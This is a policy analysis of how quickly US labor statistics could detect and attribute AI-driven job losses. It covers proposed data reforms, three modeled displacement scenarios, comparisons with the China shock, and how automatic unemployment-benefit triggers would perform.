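In a statement accompanying the 2026 budget, Congress "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects, including "job loss, creation, and displacement." The passage sets no deadline and does not specify a survey.

Nine members of the U.S. Senate (2026) followed up in March with a letter to the statistical agencies, complaining that federal data on AI lagged well behind private data. They asked the agencies to add household survey questions about AI and the tasks people do at work. They also wanted the job openings survey, JOLTS, to record the occupations and pay of people who are hired or leave their jobs, and how many hires and layoffs are directly related to AI.

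The proposed AI Workforce PREPARE Act would go further. It would write the research hub into law, add AI questions to federal surveys, and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Senator Jim Banks introduced the bill in December 2025 with support from both parties. It was still a proposal when Beech described it in August 2026.

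### Which reforms would shorten which delay?

Adding occupations to JOLTS would mainly shorten the publication delay. The government could report hires and layoffs by type of work about five weeks after each month ended, while the yearly count by occupation normally takes ten months or more. The data would also show when hiring falls without layoffs, as among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

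The small JOLTS sample would limit the detail, however. Suppose one establishment in 200 hires a programmer in a given month. A sample of 21,000 would include 105 such establishments if every one answered. If the number fell by a fifth the next month, to 84, the drop could easily be due to chance. The survey could probably provide useful monthly figures for broad groups such as office workers, but researchers would have to combine many months to study programmers. Asking employers how many layoffs were due to AI would also repeat a problem of the mass layoff program, whose respondents often did not know the cause.

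Adding job titles to unemployment insurance filings would do more to shorten the detection delay. These quarterly wage records cover nearly every employee, so they have almost no sampling error. In the earlier example of 60,000 jobs lost to software early in 2027, the current count by occupation would not show the full loss until spring 2031. Wage records with job titles could show it in the figures for the second quarter of 2027, available by the end of that year.

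Some states have added job titles, hours or work locations to their wage records, and Beech reports that more are doing so. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, urged lawmakers to add occupations to the records. A national figure would require participation from most states and a reliable way to convert titles such as "associate II" into standard occupations, and it would still omit independent contractors.

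Faster filing by employers could also shorten the publication delay. The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, which is linked to the country's largest business lobby, is leading a project to standardize and automate the reports employers send to government agencies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and two states joined a pilot. Two of the experts GAO interviewed thought modernized state systems could provide job counts almost in real time. Bureau officials doubt that these records can replace the monthly establishment survey, because they contain errors and are not yet timely enough. In late August 2026, the survey covered jobs up to July, but the near-complete count ended in December 2025 (Berger 2026, *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*).

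Revising the list of occupations more often would help track new work rather than displacement, since occupations that are losing jobs usually have a code already. IRIS's *AI and Work* (2025) describes how the iPhone led to new jobs, from app developer to Uber driver, that did not fit the existing categories. But each revision makes it harder to compare an occupation with its own past. The government could reduce this problem by adding new codes between major revisions without changing the existing ones.

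Linking records of AI use to records of employment would shorten the delay in attributing job losses to AI. Suppose two similar insurers each employ 1,000 claims clerks, and only one starts using AI. If that insurer has 800 clerks a year later and the other still has 1,000, the difference is much better evidence of AI displacement than a national fall in the number of clerks. Researchers would still have to consider whether the first insurer was already in trouble, and they would miss job losses at its suppliers and competitors.

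The Census Bureau holds both the business surveys and the wage records. Beech says the two are not linked, while the Congressional Research Service says they can be. Both can be right if the data exist but nobody regularly links them. Linking them is probably the quickest of the four reforms because it requires no new questions for employers. The results would be most useful if the wage records also included occupations.

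The table shows where the main measures stand, according to the latest information available in December 2026.

| Measure | Delay it would mainly shorten | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Census questions on AI and employment | Attribution | In use since 2025 |
| AI exposure categories | Attribution | Published August 2026 |
| Labor Department research hub | Publication | 41 partners; research still described as a plan |
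| Online household survey | Detection | Planned for 2027, possibly later |
| Occupations in JOLTS | Publication | Requested by nine senators |
| Job titles in wage records | Detection | In some states |
| More frequent occupational codes | Publication, for new work | Proposed; next revision due in 2028 |
| Linked records of AI use and jobs | Attribution | Possible, but not routine |

The Federal Reserve set up a task force in summer 2026 to look for more timely data. In December, another task force, led by the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project and the chipmaker Nvidia, recommended that the Bureau of Labor Statistics run a system combining government, business and education data on AI. The recommendation has no confirmed government funding, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action Within an Ideal 12- to 24-Month* (2026).

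### Britain and the Nordic countries

Falling response rates led Britain's Office for National Statistics to stop publishing employment and unemployment estimates from its Labour Force Survey in October 2023. By that year, fewer than one in five of the households selected for the survey were taking part. The office used tax and benefit records to produce substitute estimates. It resumed the survey estimates in February 2024 but warned users to treat them with caution.

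Britain's statistics office had been developing a new survey, conducted mainly online, but it was not ready when the old one failed. In late 2024, officials said the replacement might not take over until 2027. The American household survey is in a much better state, with a response rate of 69 percent, but Britain's experience is a good reason to finish the online version before it is urgently needed.

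Britain has one advantage over the United States. Employers report to the tax authority every time they pay their staff, so the government can publish a near-complete estimate of the number of employees a few weeks after each month ends. The estimate is available by age and industry, and the government could keep publishing it when the survey failed. But it does not show people's occupations or whether those without a job are looking for one.

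Since 2015, Norwegian employers have filed a monthly report on each employee's pay, hours and occupation, which the tax authority, the welfare agency and the statistics office all use. Danish employers also report pay every month, and researchers can use personal identification numbers to connect a worker's job with earlier jobs, education and benefits. Researchers can also use American wage records to follow people between employers, but these records are quarterly and in most states do not include occupations.

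Humlum and Vestergaard used these registers to study AI in Danish workplaces. American reformers want to link business surveys to employment records in a similar way.

Even complete records leave some doubt about what caused a job loss. An occupation with 300,000 workers in the United States would have only about 6,000 in an economy the size of Denmark's. If 300 of them lost their jobs, the registers would record the loss almost exactly, but a single company's bankruptcy could have caused it. Economists also have to explain why some workplaces adopted AI and others did not. Better records can nearly eliminate the detection delay for a large loss in one occupation but can only shorten the attribution delay.

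## Would a warning come in time to respond?

Better data would shorten some delays, but whether governments would have time to act depends mainly on how fast AI eliminates jobs. With today's statistics, job losses at the pace of the China shock could continue for five years or more before economists could explain them. A sudden collapse in employment would show up within weeks, but so many people would need help at once that state unemployment offices might take months to pay them.

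### Three scenarios

The estimates below are rough calculations, not predictions. They share five assumptions:

- Losses begin in month 1. Unemployment is then 4.3 percent, as Gizmodo reported in June 2026, in a labor force of 171 million.
- Nothing else changes employment or unemployment.
- The household survey's results for each month come out early in the next.
- Regular unemployment insurance lasts 26 weeks, the maximum in most states.
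- Once economists have identified the cause, a new program for displaced workers takes 18 months. Congress needs 12 to pass it, and agencies need 6 to hire and train staff.

The second assumption is generous, because in reality interest rates, immigration and much else would be changing too.

In the slow-loss scenario, AI eliminates 200,000 jobs a year, or about 17,000 a month. This matches the pace of the China shock, which eliminated 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011 by the highest estimate of Acemoglu and his co-authors.

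The white-collar scenario comes from Massenkoff and McCrory. In it, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers doubles from 3 to 6 percent. We assume it rises in equal steps over 12 months.

The collapse scenario adapts their extreme case, in which the most exposed tenth of workers lose their jobs and national unemployment rises by about nine percentage points. In the collapse scenario, this rise takes six months, and unemployment then stays level.

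| Month | Slow loss: total jobs lost | White-collar: exposed workers' unemployment | White-collar: national unemployment | Collapse: national unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 | 3.25% | 4.36% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 33,000 | 3.50% | 4.43% | 7.3% |
| 3 | 50,000 | 3.75% | 4.49% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 67,000 | 4.00% | 4.55% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 83,000 | 4.25% | 4.61% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 100,000 | 4.50% | 4.68% | 13.3% |
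| 9 | 150,000 | 5.25% | 4.86% | 13.3% |
| 12 | 200,000 | 6.00% | 5.05% | 13.3% |

The slow loss would never stand out in the national figures. After a year, it would still be smaller than the margin of error on the change in payroll jobs. If people left unemployment at the monthly rate Meng and Chen use, the loss would add only about 37,000 people to the number unemployed at any time, raising the unemployment rate by about 0.02 percentage points.

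How soon the loss appeared in more detailed data would depend on which workers bore it. If it fell entirely on workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, who hold roughly 6.5 million jobs, more than 8 percent of those jobs would be gone by month 33. The first payroll study of young workers came out 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If the same loss were spread evenly over the 40 million jobs in the most exposed quarter of occupations, a comparison as precise as Chandar's would take about 11 years to detect it.

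After four years, economists still disagree about what caused the decline among young workers, so month 60 is an optimistic date for identifying the cause in this scenario. Even on that schedule, a new program would start in month 78, after 1.3 million jobs had disappeared. White-collar employment has been falling at about this pace since April 2023, so something like this scenario may already have begun, though AI's share of that decline is unknown.

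In the white-collar scenario, the national unemployment rate would by month 5 be 0.3 points above its starting level, enough to meet the St. Louis Fed's test of a meaningful change. That figure would be published in month 6. The Sahm rule would be triggered by month 9's data, published in month 10. If sampling error moved the three-month average by an eighth of a point, the signal would come two months earlier or later.

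Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison would detect the losses slowly if economists kept averaging over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If the losses began in January 2027 and the gap had been zero until then, the average would not reach their one-point threshold until month 33. Economists would surely start a new comparison sooner. It would be less precise with only a few months of data, so suppose the threshold were two points over three months. The gap would reach that threshold in month 9 and, like the Sahm rule's signal, be reported in month 10.

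A slump in office work for another reason could produce the same gap. To rule that out, economists would want to compare employers that adopted AI with similar ones that did not. Wage records for the first 12 months would be available by about month 18. If the analysis took six months, economists could say in month 24 whether AI caused the gap, and a new program would follow in month 42. People laid off in month 1 would have used up their regular benefits around month 7, before the Sahm rule gave any signal.

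The collapse scenario would be easy to detect. Weekly benefit claims would rise sharply within the first month, and the unemployment rate published in month 2 would have risen by seven times the threshold for a significant monthly change. Without a pandemic or financial crisis to blame, three months of losses concentrated in exposed occupations would probably persuade most economists that AI was the main cause. Allowing a month for checking, they would reach that conclusion in month 5.

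The problem would be delivering the help. The labor economist Kathryn Anne Edwards describes the pandemic job losses as the most sudden in US history and recalls that Congress had to build a new benefit program. Anthropic (2026) notes in its economic policy framework that many state systems were overwhelmed by claims, took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. If Congress acted in month 4 and states needed three more months, extended benefits would arrive in month 7, just as the first people laid off used up their regular benefits. Retraining would take much longer to expand. About 45,000 people started courses under Trade Adjustment Assistance in fiscal year 2002, whereas the collapse would put 15 million out of work.

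| Scenario | Visible | Attributed to AI | New program for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow loss | Month 33 at the earliest | Month 60 at the earliest | Month 78 at the earliest |
| White-collar | Month 6 | Month 24 | Month 42 |
| Collapse | Month 2 | Month 5 | Month 23, or sooner in an emergency |

### Is the China shock a good guide?

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is "following the same playbook" as the China shock, but in offices instead of factories. He sees this as good news and expects AI to create more jobs than it eliminates (Rogelberg 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*). After China joined the WTO, national unemployment stayed low, cheaper parts helped American companies grow, and real value added in manufacturing rose by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024.

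The argument is weakest on the output figure, because Houseman showed that improvements in computers distort measured real value added in manufacturing. Low national unemployment is also poor evidence that a shock did little harm. Unemployment stayed low in the 2000s partly because many displaced workers stopped looking for jobs.

David Autor, who helped coin the term "China shock," rejects the comparison with AI, according to Rogelberg. He expects AI to displace workers, but by taking over particular functions in many industries and regions. Chinese competition hurt the companies that faced it by forcing down the prices they could charge, while many companies will experience AI as a gain in productivity. That could make job losses from AI harder to detect. When a furniture maker lost its customers and closed its plant, both output and employment fell. An insurer that replaces claims clerks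 with AI may report rising output and profits, so only its staffing would look unusual.

*AI versus the China Shock*, an analysis by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), argues that the differences between the two give less reason for fear. EIG measured how much Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. It found that 82 percent of American workers, including everyone outside manufacturing, worked in industries with no increase. Only about 5 percent, or 6 million people, worked in industries with an increase of at least 15 percentage points. The increase was 54 points in computers, 70 in toys and sporting goods, and 77 in footwear.

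The share of workers counted as exposed to AI depends on the threshold. Fewer than 1 percent work in occupations where AI could help complete 90 percent of tasks in half the time, but about 27 percent work in occupations where it could do so for at least half of the tasks. Nobody knows how much exposure leads to job loss.

Exposure to AI is spread much more evenly across the country than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. A town can absorb a small loss more easily than the closure of its main employer. EIG points out that Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and business closures even outside recessions, and most find other work. The slow-loss scenario would add less than 1 percent to that number.

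The even spread of AI exposure is a good reason to expect less damage to particular places, but it would also make the damage harder to attribute. *The China Syndrome* relied on large differences in exposure between commuting zones. The gap in exposure between the ten most exposed zones and the average was 4.8 times the average for Chinese imports, and is 0.2 times the average for AI. If both shocks eliminated the same total number of jobs, distributed in proportion to exposure, the difference in job losses between those zones and the average would be one twenty-fourth as large for AI. Economists therefore have to compare occupations or employers, and federal data on both are slower or harder to obtain.

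EIG also argues that workers exposed to AI can adapt more easily because they have more education and higher pay. Low-paid workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese competition lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over 16 years, relative to similar workers in other industries. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, because they moved to other companies and industries in time.

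That escape may be harder with AI. A well-paid engineer could leave a shoe company for an industry that China didn't threaten, but a programmer who changes employers may find the same coding tools at the new one. The evidence on high earners also has little bearing on people just starting a career, who have fared worst in exposed occupations since 2022.

EIG concedes that AI could hit faster or harder than trade did, but considers this unlikely because companies need computing hardware that takes time to build. It adds that the Federal Reserve could respond more effectively to a national shock than to one concentrated in a few towns. Lower interest rates would help a bartender whose customers had lost their jobs more than a claims clerk whose skills no employer needed. The China shock is therefore a reasonable guide to how long a gradual loss can go unexplained, but a poor one to how fast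 an AI shock would happen or which workers could recover from it.

### Does help have to wait for a cause?

Most of the delay in the slow-loss and white-collar scenarios comes from establishing what caused the job losses. Unemployment insurance avoids that delay because laid-off workers can qualify whatever the cause. The Economic Policy Institute makes this case in *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, which calls for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason." The National Employment Law Project (NELP) likewise argues that governments don't need to know the scale or pace of AI displacement before acting.

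The main weakness of unemployment insurance is that it covers people who lose a job but not those who can't find their first one. Equitable Growth lists entry-level, self-employed, part-time and gig workers among those the system often excludes. Employment among young workers has fallen mostly because of reduced hiring, so many of the people affected could not claim benefits.

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Wyden and three other Democratic senators released in draft in October 2026, would fill part of this gap. It would create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). If the allowance also covered people looking for a first job, they could receive it without anyone having to prove that AI caused their difficulty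 finding work.

The same bill would create Transition Wages, a program offering workers displaced by technology up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain, according to Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*. Someone would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, investigators could ask a company's customers whether they had switched to imports. An investigator looking into AI would have to ask why an employer needed fewer people, and the employer might not know or might not want to say.

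OnLabor, a blog on labor law, calls that program a starting point for helping workers affected by AI. But the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* warns that aid for "industry-specific displacement" would repeat the program's restrictive eligibility rules.

A government could avoid investigating each case by covering everyone laid off from certain occupations. Suppose 10,000 claims clerks lose their jobs, 6,000 of them because of AI. Covering everyone would also help the 4,000 who lost their jobs for other reasons, and they may need it just as much. But officials would still have to choose the occupations, and a list based on theoretical exposure to AI would include some that are growing.

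Retraining also requires a judgment about which skills employers will want. Officials may know that AI displaced a clerk without knowing what the clerk should learn next. The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* contrasts retraining with unemployment insurance, which is simple in theory because it only pays cash, and advises against relying too heavily on one kind of training.

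### How would automatic triggers perform?

A trigger written into law in advance can extend benefits without waiting for Congress. The federal Extended Benefits program, created in 1970, lengthens unemployment insurance when a state's unemployment is high. But Anthropic says the program's triggers can act late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. After the Great Recession, expanded benefits lapsed during one political dispute while unemployment was nearly 10 percent, according to a fact sheet from the Office of Senator Bennet (2024).

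Several proposals would tie a response to unemployment:

- Wyden's bill would allow 52 weeks of benefits when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent.
- Senator Brian Schatz planned a bill that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Agencies would have to give priority to employment in grants, loans and regulation.
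- The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax large AI companies to fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2 percent of the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would rise once unemployment exceeded 5 percent.
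- Anthropic proposes three stages, at about 5 percent unemployment, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. The first includes wage insurance and training grants, the second longer unemployment benefits and possibly rules that slow displacement, and the third new taxes and ways of sharing income.

OpenAI also supports expanding cash aid, training and wage insurance when disruption passes "defined thresholds," but its summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, does not specify those thresholds.

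The table applies the numerical triggers to the three scenarios, using national rates and counting publication delay. It assumes Wyden's bill uses a three-month average, as his 2025 bill did according to Congress.wiki. According to PolicyRisk, the AI tax would use a broader unemployment measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. The table assumes this measure is 0.2 percentage points above the official rate.

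| Trigger | Slow loss | White-collar | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule | Never | Month 10 | Month 2 |
| AI tax rates start to rise (above 5 percent) | Never | Month 10 | Month 2 |
| Schatz (above 5.5 percent for two quarters) | Never | Never | Month 7 |
| Anthropic's second stage (about 10 percent) | Never | Never | Month 5 |
| Wyden's 52 weeks (8.5 percent) | Never | Never | Month 5 |

The white-collar scenario leaves 1.3 million more people unemployed but raises the national rate to only about 5 percent, so it would not set off the last three triggers. It would fall within Anthropic's first stage, in which the headline figures look normal. Anthropic acknowledges that the unemployment rate is not enough and recommends also watching labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for these measures.

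High thresholds prevent false alarms. The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in July 2024, when unemployment was well below 5 percent, but none of the other triggers would have been met.

Noise causes the most trouble when the true rate is near a threshold. If true unemployment settled at 5.5 percent, each quarter's estimate would be about as likely to fall above the threshold as below it. If the errors were independent, Schatz's trigger would have about a one in four chance of being met in any given pair of quarters. State triggers are even less reliable because their samples are smaller. A state with a fiftieth of the national interviews would have a margin of error about seven times as wide. Smoothing the figures can narrow that margin, but it can also delay signs of a sudden change.

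A chance dip in the estimated unemployment rate can also end extended benefits too soon. Current rules bar a state from starting a new period of extended benefits within 13 weeks of the last one, according to a bill summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025). If a state's true rate stayed just above the threshold but one estimate fell just below it, jobless people could lose extended benefits for three months. Wyden's 2025 bill would have abolished the waiting period. Another solution is to end benefits only when the rate falls half a percentage point below the threshold for starting them.

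None of these proposals uses the gap between exposed and unexposed workers. A trigger based on a one-point gap over three months would go off in month 6 of the white-collar scenario, four months before the Sahm rule. But Massenkoff and McCrory's one-point threshold applies to an average over several years, so three-month figures could cross it by chance. Such a trigger would be better suited to starting an investigation than to releasing money.

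### False alarms and missed alarms

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* describes the risk on both sides. Overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave displaced workers without support. Acting early is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

where *p* is the probability that the displacement is real, *M* is the harm that early action would prevent and *F* is the cost of acting unnecessarily. If an unneeded program would waste $10 billion and a timely one would prevent $40 billion in losses, the government should act once the probability exceeds 20 percent. Waiting for the 95 percent confidence that researchers usually require would be a mistake.

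A missed alarm can be costly for each worker. EIG reports that low-paid workers lost 1.2 years' earnings after the China shock, which would be $48,000 for someone earning $40,000 a year. Early help would prevent only part of that loss, and nobody has measured how much.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the policy. Longer unemployment benefits cost little if the expected layoffs never happen, because few people claim them. They also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons. Anthropic cites research finding that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches in the Great Recession and the pandemic. But jobs were scarce for much of both periods, and the effect could be larger in a healthy labor market.

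Retraining costs more when the warning is wrong, because a bookkeeper who spends two years preparing for another career loses two years of pay. Tax credits for keeping staff can support unproductive companies, as Anthropic acknowledges. Restricting the use of AI could cost the most, since everyone would lose cheaper services. Anthropic would be bound by any such restrictions, and it supports them only at the second stage and only if they apply to all its competitors.

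The AI tax could raise substantial revenue even without mass displacement of workers. AI companies could sell a great deal of AI that makes employees more productive, and they would pay the starting rates even if unemployment never rose. In an ordinary recession, their tax rates would increase although AI had not caused the layoffs. Supporters nevertheless argue that the tax carries little risk. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a press release from Representative Greg Casar's office, the computer scientist Serena Booth reasons that the tax will raise little revenue if predictions of mass displacement are wrong. That would be true if AI companies could earn large revenues only by replacing workers.

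Slow recording of new work can also cause false alarms. Esposito and Zhang show how it could make a modest fall in paid hours look several times larger. A trigger based on unemployment would be less vulnerable than one based on payrolls, because the household survey counts a displaced programmer who starts freelancing as employed.

The government could also be right about AI but misjudge how long the shock will last. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, which calls for temporary support, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labor. No trigger based on the unemployment rate can show at the start which of the two is happening. Some measures for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying people's incomes more closely to disappearing jobs.

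These differences favor a staged response, in which the government takes cheap, reversible measures on weak evidence and waits for stronger evidence before taking costly ones. A gap between exposed and unexposed workers could prompt it to survey employers and prepare training places. A sustained rise in unemployment could then automatically trigger extended benefits, while restrictions on AI would require evidence that AI caused the rise.

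Some preparation has to come before any warning. A state cannot replace an old unemployment insurance computer system in the five months between the first bad figures and month 7 of a collapse. Even if the collapse never came, the new system would pay people faster in the next ordinary recession.
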